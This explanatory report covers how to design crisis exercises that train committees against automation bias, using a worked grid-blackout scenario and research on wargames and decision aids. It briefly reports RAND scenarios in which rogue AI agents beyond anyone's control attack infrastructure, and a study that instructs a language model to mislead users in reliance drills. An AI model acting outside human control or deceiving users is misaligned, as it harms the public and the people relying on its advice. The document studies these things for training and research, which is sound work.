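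For the grid committee, an opposed wargame with a very small opposing team seems worth the extra staff. The error to correct is retaliating on a wrong attribution, and the harm from that error comes from what the other state does next. If the budget doesn't cover a second team, an umpire can play the hostile state, which turns the exercise into a seminar game. A tabletop exercise would be a better start for a committee that has never met, because its members first need to learn who can order what.

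### RAND's "Day After" method

RAND, an American research institute, has used one tabletop format for more than thirty years. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, built it for the US Air Force to explore what Washington would do if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Groups of 6 to 12 people acted as advisers to the president and wrote him a decision memo at each of three steps. They began on the day of a crisis, then moved to the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Finally they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies might have prevented it. The memo is also useful for training because the group has to write down a recommendation instead of only discussing the crisis.

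The researchers considered adding an opposing team but decided against it. Games might have gone in quite different directions, making participants' strategies hard to compare, and running such games would have distracted the researchers from observing. Trainers have less need than analysts to compare twenty committees, but the distraction would be a problem for anyone with a small staff.

RAND's current series, Infinite Potential, applies the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a game runs. Ten to 16 players, who need no preparation, spend two hours as the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National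 Security Advisor, a role with a natural reason to press for a recommendation. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions, and the players discuss their options. The story then jumps forward for a second turn, usually to a worse situation. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first response. Some groups also discuss what governments could have done beforehand.

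In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. This turn is scripted, so the players' first recommendations don't change it. That makes it a tabletop exercise under the definitions used here, although RAND often calls the exercises in the series "games".

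Four groups, with 50 people in total, played this scenario in 2025. Seven were current or former heads or deputy heads of agencies or similarly senior officials, 10 were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. As a group, the players were unusually senior for this subject, but two-thirds of them had jobs that don't involve making decisions in a crisis.

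RAND had run 52 games with nine scenarios by October 2025, when the first report in the series appeared, according to Girven, who works on the project. Two reports of 2026 cover many of these games and some later ones. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In these games, former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. They wanted faster attribution, clearer lines between federal and state officials, and joint arrangements with allies.

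The other report, also from RAND, draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, advances in AGI outpace governance. The report concerns a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse", so loss of control over AI is one of several themes. RAND lists the issues players found most important and the capabilities and plans they wished they had.

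These reports record players' views but do not measure learning. RAND designed the series to find gaps in American preparations rather than to train players. Showing that players learned would require evidence that they handled a later crisis better than they would have without the game.

The players' views also depend partly on the script. In the Robot Insurgency games, the organisers withheld the attacker's identity, and players then said that rapid attribution was crucial. They may well be right, but almost any group would ask for a fact that the scenario left out. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an earlier use of the method, in which a scenario about attacks on computer networks was run six times in 1995 and revised along the way. It reports that participants almost always came to see the problem as more serious during the exercise. Two hours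 in a frightening scenario could have that effect whether or not the threat is serious. A blackout exercise could likewise leave ministers more worried about hostile hackers than the threat warrants.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has a different structure. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but the players' choices largely determine the story. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford developed it from 2018 to let people explore how a race to build advanced AI might go and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

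Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a game with four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among branches of AI. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep some of their choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, using running scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and describes the new state of the world. The limit of two actions forces a team to leave most of its concerns unaddressed, as a real cabinet must.

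A player in this game can accuse a rival, see how the rival responds and regret the accusation two turns later, which can't happen in RAND's format. But letting players choose their actions freely means the designers give up control over what they practise. It also makes the facilitator's job much harder, because the facilitator has to rule on the spot whether, for example, a government can nationalise a company.

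The evidence from these games is thin. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper, and it covers 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They completed a record form for only 17 of the games and acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Many of the groups came from university courses, student societies, think tanks and training programmes, and five games took place at conferences of effective altruists, a community already very concerned about AI risk. The paper describes recurring patterns, such as widespread espionage, but does not test whether anyone learned to decide better. It does report that players were often more engaged and inventive in person than online, which is useful to organisers who can choose the venue.

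### What makes players decide

Committees tend to postpone decisions when the scenario allows it. A deadline helps if players can foresee a consequence of missing it. It also needs to come from events in the scenario, such as an ally that will join a public statement only before its own cabinet meeting ends at 22:20. Players have to plan around that deadline, whereas they will try to negotiate if they are simply told they have twenty minutes.

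The evidence must support more than one explanation, and the explanations should call for different actions. The Robot Insurgency scenario does this well. Players wanted to move forces quickly to prevent further Chinese action around Taiwan if China had carried out the attack, but they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it, and they could hardly do both. If every explanation of the blackout led to the same response, the committee would have no reason to care which one was true.

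Some players in those games looked for "no-regret" options, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, which would make sense whoever was responsible. This is often wise in a real crisis, and players shouldn't be penalised for it. But if one option has no drawbacks, everybody will choose it within five minutes and the exercise will be over, so waiting must have drawbacks too.

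The scenario has to change in response to what the players do, whether or not it includes an opponent. In a blackout, hospitals can run out of fuel, and engineers the players send to one site are unavailable to repair another. A hostile state can also misread a precaution as preparation for war.

### Clock, moves, injects and consequences

A scenario can run in real time or jump forward, and Ready Scotland allows for both in a tabletop exercise. Real time puts players under pressure, while jumps let them see slow consequences before the exercise ends. The grid exercise runs in real time within each move and jumps forward between moves, so a fuel shortage five hours away can affect play within an hour. Announcing the jumps at the start prevents players from asking for one when they are short of time.

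A move is a period in which players receive information, choose their orders and hand them in. The committee and the hostile state's team should submit orders at the same time, as in Intelligence Rising, so that neither can wait to see what the other does. A limit of two orders per move makes the committee set priorities.

Organisers usually keep the injects in a timed list. The Cabinet Office's sample list has a column for the reaction the organisers expect from the players, which is the most useful column for spotting a bad inject. If only one reaction is possible, the inject doesn't test anything. An inject can also take a decision away from the players. The sample scenario is a suspected cyberattack on an office, and ten minutes in, senior managers order all staff to log off and shut down their computers. That is fine for a team practising how to pay salaries without computers, but it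 would spoil an exercise for the managers who must decide whether to shut down.

The British *Defence wargaming handbook* (2017) distinguishes four methods for deciding what the players' orders achieve. In the free method the umpire decides, in the rigid method written rules decide, in the semi-rigid method the umpire may overrule the written result, and in the consensual method the players agree on what would happen. The handbook notes that role play tends to lead to free or consensual rulings, presumably because people who have just argued well expect their argument to count.

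For training, it makes sense to write the physical consequences in advance and leave the political ones to the role-players. For example, the scenario can specify that fuel lorries take three hours, whoever requests them. Outcomes decided by chance need particular care, because a committee that retaliates without checking and is spared the consequences by a lucky dice roll may remember that retaliation worked.

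### How much realism to pay for

The Cabinet Office says that exercises must be realistic and that realism prepares people better for real events. Research on learning gives less support to expensive realism. *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of Learning* (2012), by Geoffrey Norman, Kelly Dore and Lawrence Grierson, reviewed 24 studies in medical education that compared lifelike simulators with simple ones, for skills from listening to hearts to resuscitation. Both kinds were better than no training, but the lifelike simulators had an average advantage of only one or two per cent.

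Virtual reality can reduce learning. In *Adding Immersive Virtual Reality to a Science Lab Simulation Causes More Presence but Less Learning* (2019), Guido Makransky, Thomas Terkildsen and Richard Mayer compared a laboratory simulation on a desktop screen with the same simulation in a headset. Their 52 university students felt more present in the headset but learned less, apparently because it overloaded them.

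Neither result comes from crisis committees, and some tasks need the physical detail. A control-room engineer learning to find one alarm among thousands, for example, needs the real alarm screen. But a minister reads a page, listens to colleagues and telephones someone, so the exercise should be realistic in the wording of the page, the delay before an answer arrives and the awkwardness of contradicting the chair. A wall of screens showing a darkened city would cost more and serve none of the four training aims.

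Too little realism is also a problem, because players who find a scenario implausible may spend their time arguing with it. An engineer from the grid operator can remove most technical absurdities in an afternoon. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes how researchers simplify wargames about nuclear crises so that they can change one thing, such as whether players receive AI advice, and repeat the game many times. The simplified game must still engage players and present a complex problem. Trainers can do the same, cutting whatever doesn't affect the decision they want people to practise.

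### The grid exercise

In the invented case, a faulty software update caused the blackout. The hostile state did break into the grid operator's office network last year, but only to spy. Seven people play the committee, and each has a card with information that the others don't have:

- The chair must announce the decision and has promised the prime minister a firm answer.
- The energy minister has the decision aid's one-page summary and its map of the grid.
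- The health minister has hospital fuel figures that are six hours old.
- The foreign minister has the ally's offer to join a public accusation, which lapses at 22:20.
- The defence minister has a plan, ready to use, for a cyberattack on the hostile state's networks.
- The intelligence adviser knows about last year's break-in.
- The grid operator's liaison official knows that engineers installed an update that morning, and is the most junior person in the room.

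Two more people play the hostile state's leaders in another room. They know their side did not cause the blackout, but they are hiding last year's spying, so their denials will sound evasive. A controller keeps time and decides the consequences of the players' actions. One staff member answers the committee's only outside telephone line, playing the engineers, the hospitals or anyone else the committee calls, and two observers take notes. The simulated decision aid can be as simple as printed pages, but its errors need careful design.

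By minute 70 the committee must choose one of three actions. It can publicly accuse the hostile state and expel its diplomats, but that state supplies a tenth of the country's electricity through a cable and might cut off the supply during the restart. It can order the cyberattack, which might start a larger conflict. Or it can announce that the cause is still unknown, but if the blackout was an attack, this loses the ally's support and leaves the attacker free to try again.

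| Minutes | Time in the story | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Before 19:00 | Briefing on roles, powers, clock and rules. It ends as the committee learns of the blackout. |
| 10–30 | 19:00–19:20 | Move 1. The aid blames the hostile state and correctly warns that hospital fuel will run out at midnight. The committee gives up to two orders. |
| 30–50 | 20:30–20:50 | Move 2. The committee hears the results of its orders and the hostile state's response. At minute 40 an engineer telephones. |
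| 50–70 | 22:00–22:20 | Move 3. Results of any checks arrive. The ally asks for an answer, and the chair announces the decision. |
| 70–115 | None | Debrief, which opens with the hostile state's team reading out its response. |
| 115–120 | None | Close. Each member names one thing to do differently, and the controller confirms that the exercise is over. |

Fuel reaches the hospitals before midnight only if the committee orders it by the second move. One of the failed substations looks normal on the map because it has stopped sending data. The committee will find this out only if someone asks what the aid doesn't monitor or sends an engineer to look. The opposing team can change the drawbacks of each option but not the evidence about the cause, so every committee has the same chance to find it. The debrief takes more than a third of the session because players can't examine their own reasoning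 while they are still deciding.

### Repairing an inject

Suppose the engineer who telephones at minute 40 has this script: "We've found the problem. It was this morning's software update, not an attack." The committee will surely abandon retaliation, as the organisers expect. But nobody will have had to question the summary, ask the junior official anything or choose between sources, because the most credible person in the story has volunteered the answer. The committee may then believe that it resisted automation bias, and the observers will have no evidence in their notes to correct that belief.

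In the repaired call, the engineer reports a symptom and asks the committee to make a choice: "Fourteen substations are refusing our restart commands. I have one spare crew. Shall I send it to the hospital district or keep it here to find out why?" Either a cyberattack or an accident could explain the problem. If someone asks what the fourteen have in common, the engineer replies that all of them received the update, and offers to test it on one of them. The test takes an hour, uses the spare crew and counts as one of the committee's two orders. If the committee orders it in move 2, the result arrives at the start of move 3. The result shows that the update alone can shut down the equipment, which makes an accident much more likely but doesn't rule out tampering with the update.

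The engineer doesn't volunteer the information if nobody asks. The committee can also learn about the update from the liaison official, who has the fact on a card, because finding a clue with only one source would depend too much on luck. The card should state only the fact. If it added "you suspect that this caused the blackout", the exercise would test whether the official dares to speak up instead of whether the chair asks.

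An organiser who knows the answer can't judge how obvious the clues are, so two colleagues who don't know it can try the injects a week before the exercise. If both name the update as soon as the engineer has spoken, the call still reveals too much. If they ask sensible questions for twenty minutes without suspecting the update, the organisers have hidden the evidence too well, and a real committee would learn only that the exercise was unfair.

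## Simulating a fallible decision aid and contradictory information

The engineer's call gives the ministers some evidence about the blackout, but most of what they know comes from the decision aid. The organisers therefore need to write the aid's output, including its mistakes, as carefully as the call.

Exercises don't need working software, because a simulated aid can evidently mislead professionals in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated product that they believed was a new AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

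The grid exercise uses printed sheets, one for each move, so that every committee faces the same errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) instead describes giving a live language model hidden instructions to mislead its user. In the paper's example, GPT-4o Mini attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition and gave a plausible explanation, although it usually named the right one. A live model lets players ask follow-up questions, but it may also make unplanned mistakes, and then the observers can't tell which errors the committee had a fair chance of catching.

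### What the aid displays

The grid aid's sheet resembles the ranked target list that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. It gives a probable cause with a confidence level, a map of the grid, a forecast of hospital fuel and a ranked list of responses. The time of the latest data appears in small type beside each item.

The organisers also write a source log, which players receive only if they ask for it. The log records where the information in each statement on the sheet came from and how it was processed. The sheet gives the cause only as "probably an intrusion (high confidence)", but the original wording, kept in the log, also allowed for a failed update.

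How much of the log to put on the sheet depends on the committee's real system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises research in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which an AI's stated uncertainty helped people notice unreliable advice. A sheet without sources or stated uncertainty is therefore a harder test, but a fair one if the ministers' real briefings also lack them.

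### How reliable the aid is, and what players know about it

The sheets for the three moves contain twenty statements that players could act on, and seventeen are true. Dratsch and colleagues established their fake product's credibility with ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The committee has no time for ten practice cases, but one early success can establish some of the same credibility. At 19:05 the aid predicts that the northern suburbs will lose power, and the controller announces the outage at 19:12, when players already have the false attribution.

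Players should know that the aid can be wrong, but not where or how often it will be wrong that day. If the organisers claimed that it never failed, players would spend the debrief arguing about whether they had been tricked. The briefing card gives invented test results in which the aid flags 90% of attacks, but also 10% of failures with other causes. The engineers know how common attacks are and will tell the committee if someone asks.

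A warning by itself doesn't achieve much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging overreliance. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't improve people's judgement of when to rely on the advice. Instruction may work better when it gives people something to do. *Check the box!*, a study of automated personnel selection, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than the control group. In the same experiment, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so the committee can't rely on having seven members to prevent it.

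### Which errors to seed, and when

Hunter and colleagues call a person over-reliant if they follow advice on a problem that they would have solved better alone. It follows that a seeded error tests reliance only if the players could have caught it. They also advise that errors should be neither too obvious nor too trivial, and that organisers who are unsure of the right level should include a range. (Their "reliance drills" are a proposal, and they describe experiments that could show whether the drills are worth the cost.)

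The grid exercise contains five common kinds of error, two of them in the same substation icon.

| Error | How it appears | What exposes it | Price of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong alarm | The aid flags the blackout as an attack | Asking the engineers how often such flags are wrong, or testing the update | Two minutes for a call; for the test, an hour of story time, the spare crew and one order |
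| Missed event | The aid gives no alert for a failed substation | Asking what the aid doesn't monitor, or sending an engineer | One question, or one order |
| Stale data | The same substation's icon is green, based on a reading from 18:38 | Looking at the time beside the icon | A few seconds |
| Confident but false summary | "Probably an intrusion (high confidence)" | Reading the original wording in the source log | Three minutes of one member's time |
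| Several reports that copy one source | In move 2, "three sources now confirm the attribution" | Seeing in the log that a cyber agency's bulletin and a news story both repeat the aid's first alert | Three minutes of one member's time |

Checks should take long enough that the committee won't make all of them, which would make the exercise too easy, but not so long that skipping them is the right decision. Reading the log and calling the engineers takes about five minutes of a twenty-minute move, which is feasible but annoying, as it would be in a real crisis.

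The aid should sometimes be right when it contradicts other sources. For example, the health minister's six-hour-old figures suggest that hospital fuel will last until dawn, while the aid has newer data and correctly forecasts that it will run out at midnight. A committee that trusts the minister will send the fuel too late.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also list failures in which an adversary feeds false sensor data to an aid. It is probably best to save this for a committee's second or third exercise, because beginners might conclude that nothing on the sheet can be trusted. All of this belongs in a separate exercise, on sheets marked as exercise material. Hunter and colleagues would allow some drills during ordinary work, but not in nuclear command and control, where misleading a user is always too dangerous.

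### What changes when people have seen an aid fail

Seeding errors makes sense only if people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested this with a simulated spacecraft. The participant supervises the cabin's air supply with an aid that raises the alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair. The participant can check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels and gas flows, each shown for ten seconds.

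In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on this task and exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid. Those who had experienced failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But even after this training, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 21% of the participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test.

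Also in 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure on 23 engineering students in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults that occurred during training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected themselves. When the aid later missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the next miss, the rates were 22% and 18%, presumably because by then the first group had experienced a miss too.

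But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with little difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms had taught them to watch only for missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, people who experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. A grid exercise with a false attribution but no green icon might therefore leave the ministers trusting green icons as much as before.

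Manzey and colleagues followed this with a study of 88 engineering students. Half of them saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, two of these students (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine (20.4%) of those for whom it was the first. Most of the difference came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses in between, where none of those who had seen the early error followed the aid and six of the others did. Among students who saw twenty correct diagnoses, the counts were two and three. The researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with groups of 22 they could easily have missed one. The protection from seeing an early error may fade during a long run of good advice, which is what officials get between crises.

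Checking the readings did not always prevent errors. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In the grid exercise, an observer who ticks a box when someone opens the source log would miss this problem. It is better for the chair to ask whoever opened the log to say aloud what it contains and whether it fits the summary.

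Other researchers are less hopeful about training. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists exposure to failures among remedies that have had little success. These conclusions fit the Berlin results if training reduces the bias without preventing it. The Berlin participants were students who spent a few hours on a technical task with clear right answers, so whether such training would help ministers is unknown.

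Players also need to find out that the aid was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a language model that argued consistently for either right or wrong answers. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned from five conversations which model to trust. The controller should end the grid exercise by handing out a list of all twenty statements, each marked true or false.

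### Whether seeded errors teach too much distrust

In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students' stated trust in the aid fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and took about twenty correct ones to recover. Their behaviour changed less. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Extra checking is harmless when a reading takes ten seconds, but if a committee checks everything, the fuel could leave too late.

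Seeded errors show a system's weaknesses vividly, and there is some evidence that this can do harm. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), researchers tested whether debugging an AI system would help people judge when to rely on it. The exercise didn't improve reliance as they had expected, and they warn that presenting a system's weaknesses may lead people to underestimate it and rely on it too little.

Organisers can test for algorithm aversion by including important good advice after the committee has had a chance to discover an error. At 22:05 in the story, the grid aid correctly warns that the main water pumps will stop at 22:45 unless someone moves a generator. One call is enough to confirm this. A committee that has just learned about the green icon may ignore the warning, which would let observers see the aversion develop during the exercise. They would not have that chance if the aid made its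 only important mistake in the last five minutes.

### Practising the search for evidence

Another approach is to have people practise good habits instead of showing them failures. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) asked participants to collect evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. In the related experiments in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to find the one hostile ship among several and decide whether it was shadowing their own ship on a parallel course or hunting it. They could wait for more movements before answering, but this took longer.

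Patton and colleagues first required participants to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, then let them choose. Given the choice, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required. They still performed better than in trials without the aid. Since that comparison involves both the aid and the training, it doesn't show how much the training contributed.

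Waiting for more evidence doesn't guarantee a much better answer. In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, people who waited for more movements did only slightly better (correlations of 0.12 and 0.21), although an earlier experiment had found a correlation of 0.40. The participants were novices doing a simplified task.

For the grid committee, the same method would be a ten-minute drill before the exercise, in which the chair must ask for the source log and make one call before every decision. The committee will probably make these checks less often once the exercise begins, but it may make them more often than a committee that has never practiced them.

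### When the opponent has the AI

Organisers can also vary what players know about the opponent's technology. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises held in early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, represented a fictional nuclear power whose rival was threatening its ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups. One knew how far the rival had built AI into its national security institutions, while the other knew only that it had done so. The experiment didn't test a decision aid for the players themselves.

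In the first of three rounds, each player picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups didn't differ significantly in the type or forcefulness of their responses, and CSIS concluded that AI capabilities had "no observable effect on strategy". There was one significant difference in the third round, after the rival carried out large conventional strikes. Players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI chose a more aggressive response, though still a non-nuclear one.

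With 29 players, the games could have detected only a large effect, so the finding of no difference is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so their choices weren't independent. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about a capability rather than having it. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, more of them from outside the United States, and a comparison with a rival that has no AI. The result can't be used to predict how the grid committee will treat its own decision aid.

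### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5% of grid failures like this one are attacks. According to the briefing card, the aid flags 90% of attacks and 10% of other failures. A flagged failure therefore has about a 32% chance of being an attack, though it is easy to mistake the 90% detection rate for that chance.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such failures, 50 are attacks, and the aid flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 failures with innocent causes. Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, so a flagged failure has about a 32% chance of being an attack. The aid classifies 90% of failures correctly, but innocent failures are so common that the 10% it wrongly flags make up most of the flags.

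Suppose that a second system of equal quality also flags the blackout. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, it will flag 90% of the 45 attacks and 10% of the 95 innocent failures. That leaves about 40.5 attacks among 50 double flags, or 81%. If the second system just repeats the first, it will flag all 140 cases again, and the chance of an attack will still be 32%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any flag, the odds of an attack are 1:19. A flag is nine times as likely in an attack as in an innocent failure (90% against 10%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by nine, giving 9:19 after one flag and 81:19 after two. If the second flag is only a copy of the first, it leaves the odds unchanged. Real sources often overlap in part. If the second system copied the first half the time and judged independently otherwise, two flags would mean a 45% chance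 of an attack.

People seem to find agreement persuasive even when it shouldn't be. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Teams that began with a correct answer switched to a wrong one in 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% of cases when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The "three sources" in move 2 exploit the same weakness.

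The 5% starting figure is the least certain number in the calculation. If the hostile state has been making threats and the committee starts at 20% instead, one flag means a 69% chance of an attack. Last year's break-in, which the intelligence adviser knows about, is a reason to raise the starting figure somewhat. The engineers' test result lowers the chance of an attack. If that result is, say, four times as likely after an accident as after an attack, the chance falls from 32% to about 11%.

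None of these figures determines what the committee should do. A 32% chance of an attack is more than enough reason to guard the remaining substations. Even at 81%, there is almost a one-in-five chance that retaliation would punish an innocent state.

### Questions for one minute

Nobody will do this arithmetic aloud at 22:10, but a minister can ask for the numbers and facts behind it. These questions take less than a minute to ask, and most of the answers are short:

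- "Out of twenty failures like this, how many turn out to be attacks?" In the grid exercise, the engineers answer "about one".
- "When it isn't an attack, how often does the aid flag one anyway?" The answer, one time in ten, is on the briefing card.
- "Where did the second and third reports get their information?" The source log shows that both came from the aid's first alert.
- "How old is the data?" For the green substation, it predates the start of the meeting.
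- "What could we check before the deadline that might prove this wrong?" The engineers offer to test the update if the committee asks in time.

"I don't know" is a useful answer to any of them. If nobody knows where the second report came from, the committee should treat it as a copy until someone finds out. These questions follow from the logic of probability, but there is little evidence on how well people use them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that surprisingly little research has directly examined how people seek out sources when deciding whether to rely on an AI.

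### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The accepted explanation is that the satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

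These facts are well established, but Petrov's reasons are known mainly from his own recollections. The incident became public in the 1990s through the memoirs of Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces. In 1999, Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that his training had led him to expect a massive American attack, and that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Ground radars detected no missiles. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and in later interviews he said he had never been sure.

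His reasons fit the grid calculation well. A real first strike would probably have involved hundreds of missiles, so five reported launches were much more likely to come from a malfunction. The five reports also came from the same satellite system, and a fault that could produce one could produce the rest. With the grid aid's numbers, five independent flags would raise the chance of an attack from 5% to over 99.9%, while one flag and four copies would raise it only to 32%. The lack of radar detections became informative only as time passed, because the radars couldn't pick up a missile until it rose above the horizon, some minutes after a satellite could detect the launch.

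Petrov's job was to report, and he had no authority to launch anything, though retellings often say he saved the world by refusing to press a button. If he had reported an attack, the report would have gone to senior commanders and political leaders, who might or might not have waited for the radars. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations maintained that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Russia had an interest in saying so, and nobody can now test what the leaders would have done with a different report.

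The reasoning Petrov used to dismiss the alarm would have led him to report an attack if his screen had shown several hundred launches and the radars had then detected them. Officials who hear the heroic version of the story may miss this and conclude that a wise officer ignores the computer.

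## Using language models as players, adversaries and umpires

The grid exercise needs six staff for its seven players. A ministry that wanted its committee to practise every month would struggle to find that many staff, especially the two who play the hostile state and must know how its government works. Language models can do parts of several of these jobs. The evidence on how well they do them is recent, and hardly any of it comes from training exercises.

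### The jobs, and how one turn works

Snow Globe is a program for open-ended wargames, in which players may try anything instead of choosing from a list. In-Q-Tel, a technology investment firm that the CIA set up, built it around language models. According to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article by Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues in the CIA's journal, the models can play allies or adversaries, advise a human player, write injects in response to players' actions, and judge outcomes. They can also play a whole game many times without people.

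In the grid exercise, a turn that combined these jobs might run like this:

1. The committee hands in two orders: expel the hostile state's diplomats, and test the update on one substation.
2. The controller passes the expulsion, which the other side would see, to a model playing the hostile state's leaders. Its instructions say that the state did not cause the blackout but wants to hide last year's spying. It replies with two orders of its own, one of them a threat to cut off the electricity cable.
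3. A second copy of the model acts as umpire. It has the true cause and the written rules, such as the hour that the test takes, and drafts a ruling on what each side's orders achieve.
4. A third copy turns the ruling into injects, such as a note from the ambassador and a call from the engineers.
5. The controller reads everything, corrects or discards what is wrong, and gives the rest to the committee.

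The copies are separate because each needs different information. If the model playing the hostile state also had the engineers' findings, its denial might mention the software update and solve the case for the committee. The controller's check takes time, and the grid exercise has no gap between moves, so the committee would have to hand in its orders about five minutes early.

Using a model to prepare a game is safer than using it during play, because an expert has time to correct its work. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) recommend using models to draft injects, prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions in the scenario.

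Brennan and colleagues regard hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, as a benefit in wargames, because the model has to invent events that fit a fictional world. That is reasonable in a game that explores what might happen, but in the grid exercise the evidence about the cause has to stay the same. An invented report of malware at a substation would make retaliation look like the right answer.

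The first game the CIA and In-Q-Tel designed together, in April 2025, gave six human players AI assistants to help them respond to a geopolitical crisis. Players could choose an assistant's temperament, from Pacifist to Aggressor. Everyone who answered the follow-up survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. (The percentages and the average rating of 4.25 out of 5 suggest four respondents rather than six.) However, a player who relied on the assistant far too much would also have said that it seemed accurate. Only one player, the most experienced at writing prompts, explicitly asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning, which is the habit the grid committee is supposed to learn.

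The choice of model also affects the game. In testing, Brennan and colleagues noticed that Mistral 7B, a small model that runs on modest hardware, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when that did not suit its assigned character. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less.

### Cheap practice against a false opponent

The first argument for using models as opponents is that they are easier to get than suitable people. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that it is hard to get a general or a member of the National Security Council to a think tank for a day, and much harder to get Russian or Chinese players with government connections. A minister can practise against a model any evening, and can lose in private. More frequent practice should probably help, but researchers who have tried models in these roles have mostly studied the models rather than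 what the players learned.

Officials who train against a language model may learn to predict the model rather than a real opponent. If the model always backs down after a public accusation, a minister who has played it ten times may expect a real government to do the same. Human role-players also get opponents wrong, but ten people will probably do so in different ways. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. Playing many games against the same model could therefore do harm, because each game would repeat the same false lesson.

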